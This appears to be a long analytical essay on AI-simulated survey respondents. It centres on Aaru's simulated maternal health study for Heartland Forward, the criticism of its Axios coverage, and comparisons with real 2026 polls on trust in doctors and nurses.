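Brown goes further, arguing that simulation is most valuable where honest polling is impossible, as in North Korea or Russia. He grants that models carry biases from their training data, but considers a rough estimate better than none. That may be right, though nobody could check such an estimate. Brown also writes that AI polls, unlike the claims of activists, are not "funded by advocacy organizations with a stake in the answer", but Heartland Forward's study is a clear counterexample.

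### Warner's case for a different tool

Warner doesn't think simulation should replace polling. He told Silver Bulletin that it is like a saw for researchers who already had a hammer and a screwdriver, and that nobody should use the saw to do the hammer's job. Electric Twin typically starts with a lot of data on several thousand people and predicts how they would answer another question. Warner expects this approach to help model turnout, but probably not to work better than asking people how they will vote.

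Academic tests of silicon sampling have often gone badly, but Warner replies that a researcher's failure does not mean a company with more time and money will fail too. Electric Twin makes several predictions for each simulated respondent, using different models and prompts, and averages them. This can cancel out some of the individual models' quirks, but not the errors they all share. Warner showed Silver Bulletin a comparison in which Electric Twin's method beat one from a recent academic paper.

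The argument is reasonable but limited. Cummins's 252 versions give it some support, since the details of construction seem to matter so much that one poor result can't discredit every version. But a good result can't be generalized either, especially to a system whose details are secret. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even a good match between models and people in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in the next. In one large comparison they cite, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that experiments had found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

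So each company has to show that its system works for the kind of question being asked. Warner can do that for Electric Twin by publishing tests, but those tests would provide little evidence about Aaru's system.

### Combining simulated and human answers

There is a way to use a flawed simulation without having to trust it. The pollster questions real people, runs the simulation on those same people to see how far off it is, and corrects the simulated total by that amount. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, set out the method as a sum:

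*corrected estimate = average prediction for a large population file + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the poll*

Suppose a simulation of a large census file estimates that 52.6% of the population trusts physicians. A pollster then interviews 1,000 people and finds that 61% of them trust physicians, while the simulation predicts 53% for the same people. The simulation was 8 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 52.6 + 8, or 60.6%. This is slightly below the poll's 61% because the people interviewed happened to have profiles associated with slightly more trust than the population's, and the correction adjusts for that difference. If the simulation is wrong by the same amount everywhere, its error cancels out completely.

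The gain depends on how much of the variation in people's answers the simulation can predict. If it predicts a tenth of that variation, a poll of 1,000 becomes as precise as one of about 1,110. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys. Models trained on real survey answers made the samples as precise as ones about 7% to 12% larger, and language models produced smaller gains. These savings are worthwhile when interviews are expensive, but nearly all the precision still comes from the real respondents.

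The method also can't correct for a poll's low response rate. It bases its correction on the people who took part, so if they are unusually trusting, the corrected figure will be too high as well.

Romberg and colleagues propose a hybrid panel, in which people and language models both contribute to a survey repeated over time. Each person might answer only part of the questionnaire while a model predicts the rest, and later rounds would ask the person the missing questions to check the predictions. This would reduce fatigue without removing the respondents. In a pilot with 1,201 people in Germany, 83% said they would be likely to join an ordinary panel and 69% a hybrid one. People willing to join a hybrid panel were also more positive about AI, which could introduce a new bias.

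In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Manoel Horta Ribeiro says a well-established framework already exists for combining real and simulated respondents. Simply adding simulated respondents to a sample is much cruder, because nothing corrects their errors. Silver Bulletin reports that even Warner does not find the Public Sentiment Institute's version of this particularly defensible. FiftyPlusOne's ban covers every kind of hybrid. That seems stricter than necessary for a properly corrected estimate, but it spares the site from judging each pollster's corrections.

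Heartland Forward's study had no human answers, so there was nothing to correct it with.

### Which uses the case supports

The case for simulated respondents is strongest in early, private work that someone will check later. Hullman and colleagues suggest simulating a planned study to find instructions that people may misunderstand, or to choose the most promising of several designs before testing it on people. Warner recommends simulation for "exploratory and iterative audience research" (Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*). Researchers at Prolific, a company that supplies human survey participants, reached a similar view after trying to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans (Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*). Prolific has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Warner has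 the opposite interest.

Simulated respondents are well suited to helping choose messengers for a maternal health campaign. Heartland Forward could have had Aaru compare doctors, nurses, ministers and governors, then drafted advertisements around the most promising and shown them to real mothers. If the simulation had been wrong, the campaign would have lost a little time.

This case does not support using simulated respondents for public claims about what most Americans think. Nobody checks the number before readers see it, and readers cannot check it themselves. Several people in the business are also cautious about this use, including Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant builds simulated respondents for political canvassing. He told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility. Brown's exception for places where polling is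 impossible doesn't apply to the United States, where the same campaign polled real voters in July. Only Aaru's boldest claim, that it beats surveys outright, would justify publishing the figure as public opinion, and Aaru supports that claim with evidence from votes and purchases.

### No direct reply to the critics

Neither Aaru nor Heartland Forward appears to have replied publicly to the criticism of the Axios story. In August, Heartland Forward's (2026) press release still described the method the same way. Koh gave at least two interviews in June, and neither published account mentions the episode.

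The closest thing to an answer is the sales pitch Koh described to Roytburg: "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model." Aaru invites sceptical clients to give it the questions from an old survey, withhold the results, and then compare them with the simulation's. That is a reasonable way to persuade a company that has old surveys, but readers of Axios AM had no such results to compare.

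## The case against treating simulated answers as public opinion

Aaru's simulation put trust in physicians at 52.6%. Several critics of the Axios story would object to publishing that figure as public opinion even if a good poll taken the same week had produced the same result, because nobody had expressed the opinions the simulation described.

### Weatherby and Recht's argument

Weatherby and Recht opened their Times essay with the Axios story. They called the findings "made up" and wrote, "No people were involved in the creation of these opinions." They argue, in a passage Tangermann quotes, that such data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". A simulation could therefore produce the right percentage and still be worthless as a report of opinion, because it summarises nobody's beliefs.

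Recht explained the reasoning more fully in a blog post of 7 April, Theory of Computing Report's *Unreal Is Here* (2026). If 610 of 1,000 people tell a pollster that they trust nurses, then 61% is a summary of their answers. It becomes a measurement when the pollster takes it as the share of all adults who trust nurses, and a prediction when a campaign uses it to guess how the public will receive an advertisement with a nurse in it. Recht thinks people move from one meaning to the next without noticing, and he blames election coverage for making prediction the main purpose of polls. If prediction is all anyone wants, he writes, there is no need to question people, and other data may well work better. Aaru's founders say much the same when they sell their product, but Recht disagrees with them about whether prediction is what polls are for.

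Weatherby and Recht also warn that simulated polls could "influence public opinion itself" instead of reporting it. Polls of people influence opinion too, and sponsors often hope they will, but those polls report what some voters have said. If a simulation produces the figure that three-quarters of voters want longer Medicaid coverage after a birth, a governor who reads it feels pressure from the public even though no voters were asked.

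Recht says both authors consider the polling industry harmful to the public sphere, and their essay does not defend it. In their view, pollsters prepared the way for silicon sampling. So few people answer polls that pollsters already rely on statistical models, and the logical next step then looks like leaving out the people, who are the expensive part. Recht refers to the "Nate Silverization" of political coverage. Yet Silver's newsletter and Morris's website, which both depend on polls, take the same position as the essay on simulated respondents.

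### Being asked

Morris bases his objection in FiftyPlusOne on what polls do for a democracy. George Gallup, who developed much of modern polling, wanted it to "take the pulse of democracy". The political scientist Sidney Verba used to say that polls come close to a democratic ideal by giving everyone an equal chance to take part. A simulation gives nobody that chance, since it only infers what people would probably say. Morris, who has written academic reports on such systems, expects some to become very accurate, perhaps soon, but he would still not call their results polls.

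In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy takes the same position. Pew has tested AI in place of respondents only to learn how well it works, never for published results. Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers. In her view, polls tell leaders what hardships people are going through and what they want the government to do about them. Her main concern is that leaders who assume AI already has this information may misunderstand what is happening.

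Heartland Forward's study was about hardship. A woman whose nurses ignored her pain after a difficult birth can tell a pollster that she no longer trusts nurses. Her answer would barely change the national figure, but a simulation, unlike a poll, would not include it.

Real polls fall short of this democratic ideal, though. A typical national poll questions about 1,000 people out of more than 250 million adults, and many online pollsters only question people who have signed up. For everyone else, the benefit is that someone in their position might be asked and give an answer that no one expected. This is a more modest benefit than Verba's equal chance, but a simulation doesn't provide it either.

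Some people who sell simulations agree. James He, co-founder of Artificial Societies, a company that creates AI personas, told Key that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy "should speak to real people". He hopes policymakers will consult an artificial society alongside the people their decisions affect. This view is more telling from someone who sells simulations than from Pew, which has built its reputation on interviews and could be expected to defend them.

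### Changes that nobody told the model about

Eli McKown-Dawson, who wrote Silver Bulletin's article on the episode, argues that polling collects new data, while a simulation only predicts what a poll would find. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told him that using a simulation means "asking the machine to tell you what you already believe".

Nate Silver added a comment to the article, using the example of a young Black man who voted for Trump. Such voters are hard to reach, and a model might estimate their views reasonably well from past patterns, much as Silver's election forecasts fill gaps in the polls. But if the group's opinions shift, the model will miss it. Silver concludes that AI makes interviews more valuable, because when anyone can easily draw inferences, the advantage goes to whoever has data that competitors lack.

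If trust in nurses collapsed among young rural mothers because of videos shared in private chats, a pollster who had never heard of the videos could still detect the collapse by asking the mothers whether they trust nurses. A simulation would show it only if its data included the videos or something they caused.

The claim that silicon sampling produces no new data is too strong if it covers everything a company like Aaru does. Aaru's simulated respondents take in fresh news, and the spending and health records it uses are new data. But those records show what people did, and opinion has to be inferred from them. Simulated voters' reaction to the news is a forecast, and checking it still requires questioning real voters.

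Forecasting is hardest when events have no precedent. Fintan Smith, a former YouGov researcher who co-founded the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, asked Key to imagine the main party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people in the face. A language model would have no reference point for how voters would react. Pollsters wouldn't know either, but they could ask voters. Smith would accept simulation for a routine market research tracker, where surprises are rarer and matter less.

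Morris also worries that polls and simulations could come to rely on each other. Simulation companies may learn from poll data, while some pollsters add simulated answers to their polls. Each method would then partly copy the other, and both could miss a real change in opinion.

### The reply that polls are models too

The best answer to all these critics is that modern polls also depend heavily on modelling. Aaru pointed to pollsters' modelling choices in its note on the maternal health study, and some of the best evidence comes from Morris. He wrote that "all polls are models now" in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers, in September 2026, less than six months after banning simulated polls from FiftyPlusOne.

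Morris cites an estimate that even the most rigorous surveys now get answers from only 1.6% to 3.4% of the people they approach. Pollsters then weight the answers and have a lot of freedom in how they do it. In Morris's own polls from May to July, Democrats led by 7.1 points when people were asked about their vote for Congress. When he reweighted the same interviews using other defensible assumptions about how many Americans belong to each party, the lead was 7.9, 8.7 or 9.2 points.

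The choice can matter even more in a primary. One pollster's raw interviews in Wisconsin missed the margin in August's Democratic primary for governor by about 24 points. Morris reweighted the interviews so that the respondents resembled the people who usually vote in August, and the error fell to about 10 points.

Weighting can also make a poll worse. If the less educated people who answer are unusually interested in politics, counting them more heavily gives extra influence to people who don't represent their group. Pew found in 2018 that the best adjustment it tested removed only about 30% of the original bias. Morris guesses that a typical poll today is at least half modelling.

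The November midterm elections were another example. Polls in the last three weeks showed Democrats leading the national House vote by about 9 points, but the party was on course to win it by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of the miss on pollsters' assumptions about who would vote.

All this weakens the argument about voice. When 97 out of 100 people don't answer, the pollster has to let the other three speak for them, which amounts to a guess about what the silent majority thinks. Still, a weighted poll and a simulation get their percentages from different things:

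*poll estimate = average of (weight × person's answer)*

*simulated estimate = average of (weight × predicted answer)*

A poll's overall result is a weighted average of people's answers. Suppose 45% of rural respondents and 55% of the others trust physicians. However heavily the pollster weights each group, the overall result has to fall between 45% and 55%. If trust then drops by 10 points in both groups and the pollster keeps the same weights, the next poll's result also drops by 10 points, even if those weights are wrong. Bad weighting can badly distort a poll, but the result still depends on what people said. A simulated result stays the same until someone changes the model or the information going into it.

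The same applies to assumptions about turnout. A pollster who decides that someone is unlikely to vote may leave out that person's answer, but doesn't write a new one. Turnout also doesn't affect how many adults trust physicians, so the main cause of the 2026 miss would not have affected a version of Heartland Forward's study that surveyed real people.

Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, is harder to classify. An analyst using MRP fits a statistical model to a survey's answers, estimates the opinion of each type of person in each place, and combines the estimates using census counts. The estimate for a small state can include answers from only a handful of its residents, or from none. Recht treats MRP as an example of pollsters already mixing simulated reality into their results, and he has a point. But the analyst fits the model to answers that people have just given,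 so different answers would have led to different estimates. Morris counts MRP among the normal ways of adjusting a poll, while Silver Bulletin refuses to treat its results as polls. Heartland Forward's study was a much clearer case of simulation, because Aaru had collected no answers for it.

Polls of real people can be dishonest too. In August, Strength In Numbers (2026) reported that the Public Sentiment Institute, which had earlier mixed AI respondents into a poll, had admitted to counting some respondents who chose Jay Collins in Florida's primary for governor as supporters of James Fishback. FiftyPlusOne (2026) found that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. Fishback got 10% of the vote, and Collins finished in the mid-20s. The firm could have used weighting to make Collins's supporters count for less, which it would have had to justify, but it changed some of their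 answers instead.

### Whether "made up" is fair

That same month, a polling outfit called Median Strategies admitted that it had invented its results entirely. It had appeared online at the start of August, promising "Trustworthy polling, rebuilt". *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the outfit published at least three polls, from Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles, and then told the Los Angeles Times that they were fake. By then Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, had shared the poll that put her about 12 points ahead. The Wisconsin poll had Francesca Hong leading the primary by 23 points, but she lost by half a point.

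Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, was behind Median. According to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, he wanted to see how easily fake polls would spread, and he apologised to the campaigns.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, condemned the polls on 19 August. AAPOR (2026) used almost the same words as Weatherby and Recht, writing that the responses were "simply made up" and that "No individuals responded to survey questions." The second statement is also true of Heartland Forward's study.

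The cases are otherwise very different. Median falsely claimed to have used a voter file and questioned voters. Heartland Forward named Aaru and wrote that the method was a simulation, though in language a reader could easily mistake for a description of fieldwork. AAPOR accused Median of deliberately misleading the public, and nothing published about Heartland Forward supports an accusation that serious. But Heartland Forward's disclosure didn't work very well. Recht writes that Mike Allen did not realise he was reporting on a simulation, but gives no source.

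The numbers also came about differently. Prakash could have given Bass a lead of 2 points or 20. Aaru's 52.6% presumably came from running its system on a set of profiles, with data limiting the possible results. It is hard to know how tight those limits were because Aaru keeps most of the system secret.

Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation start-up Semilattice, complained to Key that even the word "synthetic" makes people think of fakes. He hopes simulated opinion will one day seem as normal as the weather forecast. The comparison is apt, and it shows what went wrong in March. A forecast of 10 millimetres of rain isn't made up, but a forecaster who published it as a rain gauge reading would be misleading people, even if 10 millimetres then fell.

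"Made up" fairly describes the respondents and their answers. It is too harsh for the percentage if it suggests that someone picked the number or meant to deceive. The phrase fits best where the publishers made claims that went beyond the simulation, as Heartland Forward did when it described complications that respondents "report" and Axios did when it referred to people's "own" doctors.

Axios has since used these words loosely. Its August 2026 article *Synthetic everything is warping America* begins with Median Strategies and warns of a flood of "synthetic and outright fabricated content", from deepfakes of politicians to imaginary weather. The article does not mention that Axios had itself published a simulated finding five months earlier.

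### What the polling averages leave out

The argument has led sites that average polls to exclude fully simulated ones. FiftyPlusOne announced its ban in March, and Morris gave a statistical reason as well as the democratic one. Averaging works because pollsters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Simulations built from similar text and data are likely to make similar mistakes, so adding more of them could push the average further in the wrong direction.

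Silver Bulletin also does not treat AI simulations as polls. The version of its rules online in January 2026, *How Silver Bulletin calculates our polling averages*, did not mention AI, but it excluded faked data and any "polls" that blend or smooth their data with methods such as MRP. McKown-Dawson puts silicon sampling in the same category as MRP and election forecasts, as a model that may be useful but can't replace a poll. Decision Desk HQ's *Polling Methodology* is more explicit, requiring answers from "real people - not synthetic or AI-generated respondents".

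These policies would make sense even if simulations were accurate, although polling averages did better in the first results from the midterms, reported in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The policies make it easy to exclude a company that openly labels its respondents as simulated, but they depend on pollsters telling the truth. Wedgewood Polls began releasing election polls in June, and The New York Times, FiftyPlusOne and Decision Desk HQ all picked up its numbers, which stayed in the averages for months. On 20 October, after FiftyPlusOne had examined its raw data, the firm admitted to fabricating results, according to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026). Decision Desk HQ then removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

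Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, had seen the danger in August. She had excluded Median's polls because the firm did not reply to her questions, but she told the Associated Press that polling is "an industry built on trust" and that the polls might have been included if the firm had given plausible answers.

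## How far the trust figure can be relied on

Keeping simulations out of polling averages doesn't settle whether a particular simulated figure is right. Aaru's 52.6% for trust in physicians could be close to what Americans would have told a pollster in March 2026, or far from it. Axios described it as "a majority", which leaves little room for error because the figure is only 2.6 percentage points above half. The figure for nurses, 52.1%, is 2.1 points above half.

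### What a sample of 1,000 could show

Suppose a pollster had got 52.6% by questioning 1,000 people picked purely at random. For a share *p* among *n* people, the usual formula for the margin of sampling error is:

*margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

With the 1.96 multiplier, about 95 samples in 100 will give a share within the margin of the population's true share. When *p* is 0.526 and *n* is 1,000, the margin is 3.1 points. A poll of that size would put trust in physicians between 49.5% and 55.7%, so the true share might be slightly below half. The poll could not have established the majority on its own. That would take about 1,420 people for physicians and about 2,170 for nurses.

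In practice, a poll needs more interviews than this because pollsters weight the answers, which makes the result less stable. The "design effect" is the number by which weighting multiplies the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026) gives a design effect of 2.05 for a February survey of 1,650 adults. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 800, with a margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 2.4. At the same design effect, it would take roughly 2,900 interviews to establish that a 52.6% result reflects a majority.

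These problems all arise because the figure is so close to half. If 86% of people trust doctors, a random sample of 100 is more than enough to show that a majority do.

### Model error and simulation noise

Simulated respondents cost so little that sample size stops being a problem. With 100,000 of them, the same formula gives a margin of 0.3 points and a range of 52.3% to 52.9%, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a majority. But the 0.3 points cover only random variation between runs, meaning how much the result would move if Aaru generated a fresh set of profiles and ran the same system again. They don't cover the possibility that the system is wrong about people. The error in a simulated figure has two parts:

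*total error = model error + simulation noise*

With unlimited simulated respondents, the percentage giving a particular answer would settle at a fixed value. Model error is the difference between that value and the percentage of the population who would give that answer. Simulation noise is the difference between that value and the result of a single run. Adding simulated respondents reduces the noise but not the model error.

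If Aaru's system settles on 52.6% and the true share is 49.9%, the model error is 2.7 points and most people do not trust physicians. The table shows what happens in this case as the simulation grows, with the 2.7 points subtracted in the last column.

| Simulated respondents | Simulation noise, in points | Range around 52.6% | Range after subtracting a model error of 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
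| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 49.5% to 55.7% | 46.8% to 53.0% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 51.2% to 54.0% | 48.5% to 51.3% |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 | 52.3% to 52.9% | 49.6% to 50.2% |

The range around 52.6% includes the true figure of 49.9% with 1,000 simulated respondents but not with 100,000, so the larger simulation is more misleading. Aaru's typical study in 2024 had about 5,000 simulated respondents. If the maternal health study was that size, noise alone would be too small to erase the majority, and whether the majority is real would depend on the model error.

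When Verasight increased the number of simulated respondents in its own simulation from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

The trust result is also oddly uniform. Heartland Forward claimed that majorities "in every audience" trusted physicians and nurses. If trust is above 50% in every region and 52.6% nationally, the regions exceed half by only 2.6 points on average. The same applies to any other set of groups that together make up the population. Yet the simulated respondents differed a lot on other questions, with a gap of more than 22 points between the shares of Black and white respondents who were extremely concerned about maternal mortality.

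Trust in physicians may really be that even across the country, but the simulation could also have produced the pattern. FiftyPlusOne cites evidence that simulated respondents' answers vary less than real people's. If the national figure were 86%, majorities in every group would not be surprising.

### Why averaging several simulations may not help

A cautious client might buy simulations from several companies and average them. This works well if the companies make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each of *k* simulations has a typical error of *s* points, and let *r* stand for how closely the errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Then:

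*typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) / k)*

If ten simulations each have a typical error of 6 points and their errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the typical error to 1.9 points. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.8, the typical error of the average is still 5.4 points. It would also be 5.4 with a thousand simulations, because adding more doesn't remove the error they share.

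Tests support Morris's warning that simulations share errors. Verasight combined models from the GPT and Claude families, made by different companies, and the overall error hardly changed. According to FiftyPlusOne, a February 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared language models' daily answers with high-quality polls from the 2024 election. Every model overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, often by a lot, so an average of the models would have overestimated it too.

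Polls of people can also share errors. In November, most pollsters underestimated the Democrats' lead. So agreement between polls doesn't prove they're accurate either, though a pollster can at least ask new people.

### What people told pollsters in 2026

Several organisations, including Axios, questioned people about trust in doctors and nurses in 2026, and their results are far above 52.6%. In the 6 to 9 March survey behind Axios's story on weight-loss drugs, Ipsos (2026) found that 86% of respondents had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in health information from "Your personal doctor".

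When Axios reported on 19 March that most people trust their own doctors, it already had a measurement of nearly the same thing from real people, which showed a much bigger majority than the one it reported.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks a slightly different question: how confident people are that their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider is "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health". The share who were very or somewhat confident was 86% in February and 87% in both April and August. The center's release on the August survey (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that confidence has been steady since 2023 and that 4% of respondents had no provider. Excluding them would raise the August figure to about 91%.

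The February survey also appears in a news story from the American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, which can make one finding look like two. *Most Americans lack confidence in health info from federal leaders* (O'Reilly, 2026) rounds the 86% up to "nearly 90%" and describes the result as trust in people's "own primary care physicians", although Annenberg's question covered nurses and other providers. Reporters loosen the wording of real polls too, but this survey's answers came from 1,650 people and anyone can look up the question.

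KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in the summer that 86% of adults, including large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, had at least a fair amount of trust in their own doctor or provider for reliable health information. A February poll for the California Health Care Foundation found that 90% of California residents trusted nurses and 84% trusted their personal doctor (*Key Takeaways*, CHCF, 2026).

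The best comparison for doctors and nurses in general is *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. Interviewing began on 19 March, the day the Axios story appeared. Of the adults polled, 89% trusted nurses' recommendations to improve health, and 88% trusted doctors'.

| Organisation | Dates and sample | What the question was about | Result |
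|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 3–17 February, 1,650 US adults | Own doctor, nurse or other provider, as a source of trustworthy public health information | 86% confident |
| CHCF | February, 1,038 Californians | Nurses; own doctor | 90%; 84% |
| Ipsos, for Axios | 6–9 March, 1,225 US adults | Own doctor, for information on health topics | 86% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | 19 March–1 April, up to 2,205 US adults | Nurses' and doctors' recommendations to improve health | 89%; 88% |
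| KFF | Summer, US adults | Own doctor or provider, for reliable health information | 86% |
| Aaru, for Heartland Forward | Released 19 March, no people | Physicians and nurses as messengers on maternal health | 52.6%; 52.1% |

### Three different questions about trust

Aaru probably asked its simulated respondents a different question, so the difference of about 33 points between 86 and 52.6 is probably not a fair measure of its error.

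Trust in one's own doctor depends on personal experience, and people who dislike their doctor can often find another one, which pushes the figure up. Trust in doctors in general is a judgement about a profession made up mostly of people the respondent will never meet, and it can also reflect feelings about hospitals, insurers and bills. In the California poll, only 54% trusted the health care system, 30 points fewer than trusted their own doctor. The questionnaire published by CHCF (2026) has a separate item on whether "Doctors in general" can be trusted "to do what is right for you and your family".

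Even questions about the whole profession measure different things. In April, KFF asked people whether they trusted doctors and other providers to act in the public's best interest, and most did. That question is about motives, and someone could think that doctors mean well and still doubt their advice.

Trust in a doctor as a messenger also depends on the subject and the setting. In the March Ipsos survey, 86% of the 1,225 respondents trusted health information from "Your personal doctor". On the same scale, only 58% trusted it from medical professionals who post on social media. If Aaru's simulated respondents were judging a physician in a campaign advertisement, 52.6% would not be an absurd result.

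The subject could also lower the figure, because people may trust doctors less on childbirth than on, say, blood pressure. KFF notes that research and polling have documented maternity care that was disrespectful or given without women's consent. None of the polls in the table was specifically about maternal health, so they can't show what a poll of people would have found on Aaru's question.

The trust figure also depends on which answers count as trust. Of the people Ipsos interviewed, 41% trusted their personal doctor "a great deal" and 44% "a fair amount". Counting only the first group gives a minority, while counting both gives a large majority. Heartland Forward has not explained what counted as trust in its study. If the simulated respondents had to pick a few names from a list, each name would also score lower than if they had rated every name separately.

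Most of the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the questions asked than from model error. Ipsos has asked about personal doctors since February 2023, and the result has always been between 83% and 89%. A simulation that had learned from published polls should have come close to that if asked about people's own doctors. A very large model error is still possible, but there is no way to tell without the question Aaru used.

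The first half of Axios's sentence is true. Most people trust their own doctors, and polls of real people are far better evidence of this than Aaru's study could be. The part about credibility resting on "state-level channels" has weaker support. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 66% trusted state health departments, slightly below the 70% who trusted local ones, and 50% trusted state elected officials such as the governor. Ipsos found that 30% trusted health information from the governor, and KFF found that 38% trusted it from state government officials.

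Heartland Forward's claim that health care professionals are the "only" messengers trusted by a majority everywhere also looks doubtful. In the poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 81% trusted recommendations from friends and family and 78% trusted university scientists. Those are national figures, so trust in either group could be below half in some places, but only if it were far lower there than nationally.

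### How simulations did in Verasight's tests

The most detailed recent tests come from Verasight, which ran four experiments and published the full set in June 2026. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it gains if simulations look bad. Morris, who had announced FiftyPlusOne's ban on simulated polls in March, co-wrote the report with two others. But Verasight published its prompts and the error on every question in the final experiment, so its work is easier to check than anything Aaru has released.

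In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini simulated the answers of 1,500 real respondents and missed Trump's approval rating by about 4 points. It gave approving answers for about a fifth of the respondents who disapproved of him. Many such mistakes cancelled out in the total, but not within small groups, where errors reached 30 points. On a less familiar question, about local zoning rules for housing, the model made the wrong answer the most common and produced almost no "don't know" responses.

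Verasight then added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the information it gave the model, and switched to GPT-5. Predictions of the vote for Congress improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse.

The third experiment is the most relevant to maternal health. Verasight simulated 2,000 respondents' answers to 52 questions, most of them not political, about health care, education, technology and other subjects. Across 305 possible answers, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 14.5 points. Verasight left questions that let people choose several answers out of the main analysis because the simulation did so badly on them. Aaru used the same format if it asked its simulated respondents to choose trusted messengers from a list.

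An error of up to 14.5 points would put the true figure for physicians between 38% and 67%. Even 67% is well below 86%, which is another reason to suspect that Aaru's question was different.

For the last experiment, Verasight tried to build the best simulation it could. It called the system THESEUS. The steps were:

1. Draw 1,000 profiles of adult citizens from census records, with details such as age, income and state.
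2. Use interviews with about 15,000 real people to estimate each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits.
3. Have GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each simulated person is to choose each answer to 16 questions.
4. Weight the results to match the population, then compare them with what real respondents had answered.

The average error was 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points on the vote for Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, about what you would expect from a second poll of 1,000 people, which shows that silicon sampling can work. But the error was 6.5 points on government health insurance for everyone, 11.0 on a choice about the federal budget, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela.

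On 14 of the 16 questions, the average error was greater than the 2.7 points that would overturn Aaru's majority if its figure were too high. An error in the other direction would leave the majority intact.

Verasight's explanation is that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in opinions of Trump, so a model needs little information beyond someone's politics to predict their opinion of him. But large majorities in every political group trust their own doctor, so someone's party is little help in predicting whether they are an exception. To predict that, a model would need information about matters such as a bad diagnosis or an unexpected bill.

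Including respondents' politics didn't guarantee accurate results within political groups, either. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans because it pulled both parties' answers towards an even split. Giving it current news made most answers worse. The simulated respondents treated a summary of national opinion as an instruction, and their answers became too similar.

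News can change trust a great deal, however. In polls by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, trust in the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, and from 92% to 34% among Democrats. A simulation that relied on opinions from early 2025 would have missed this drop, but it would have been fairly accurate about trust in personal doctors, which had barely changed.

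Verasight's tests used THESEUS rather than Aaru's system, so the maternal health study didn't necessarily have the same errors. Other results have been more favorable to simulation, such as Electric Twin's comparison with seven online survey services. But Verasight's tests still give reason to doubt the trust figure, because trust in messengers on maternal health is much more like the questions THESEUS got wrong than the two it got right.

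In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found some of the same problems when they compared ChatGPT's answers with the American National Election Study, a major academic survey of voters. According to FiftyPlusOne's summary, ChatGPT could sometimes reproduce broad averages, but its answers varied too little and often got the relationships between traits and opinions wrong. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But two years later, Verasight's simulated respondents still gave answers that bunched together, even with much newer models.

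John Hagner, the Democratic pollster, has heard that early experiments could not get simulated respondents to be as negative as real people. If Aaru's system has the same problem, real trust in physicians as messengers could be below 52.6%, and an upward bias of only 2.6 points would be enough to create the majority.

### Aaru's own record

Aaru's best-known public test was the 2024 presidential election. On 2 November its model gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning, and two days later it showed her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won all four states and the presidency.

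This is weaker evidence against Aaru than it seems. A 50.5% chance is close to a coin toss, and a prominent forecast built on ordinary polls gave Harris 48.2% on the same day. The errors in the four states are also not independent, because a model that overestimates a candidate in Michigan will probably do so in Wisconsin too.

Aaru's 2024 election forecast does not support the claim that Aaru beats polls. Cameron Fink defended the result as "within margin of error", but for a simulation that phrase can only refer to the noise. Aaru has also changed its system since 2024, so the forecast is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of the March study.

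The report Aaru produced with EY is more recent and looks better for the company. It has two examples in which a simulation came closer to a real-world outcome than a survey did.

Aaru's estimate about heirs and wealth managers was closer than a bad survey, but it was still 10 to 20 points too high. That accuracy is useful to a company deciding how many customers it may lose, but not enough to support a claim that depends on 2.6 points.

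### Validation of the maternal health study

Heartland Forward's topline sheet describes Aaru's data as "exceptionally accurate", citing its use by companies to test products and by film studios to study audiences. That use doesn't show that the data is accurate. Neither the sheet nor Heartland Forward's press release compares Aaru's results with people's answers.

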